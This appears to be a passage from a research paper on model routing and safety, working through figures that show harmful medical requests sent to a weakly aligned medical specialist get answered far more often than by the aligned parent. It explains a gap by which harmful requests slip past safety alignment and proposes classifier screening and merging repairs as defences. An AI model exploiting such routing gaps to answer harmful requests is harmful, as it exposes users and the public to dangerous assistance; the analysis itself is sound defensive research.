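Routing shows most clearly why safety and task skills are hard to separate. Suppose the aligned parent answers 2% of harmful requests and the medical specialist answers 42%. If the router sends 90% of general harmful requests to the parent and the rest to the specialist, the system answers 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 42% = 6% of them. But harmful medical requests look like other medical requests, so the router may send them to the specialist. If it sends 80% of them there, the system answers 34%, hardly better than the specialist alone. Screening every request with a safety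 classifier first would help, as would repairing the specialist with one of the merging methods before putting it behind the router.
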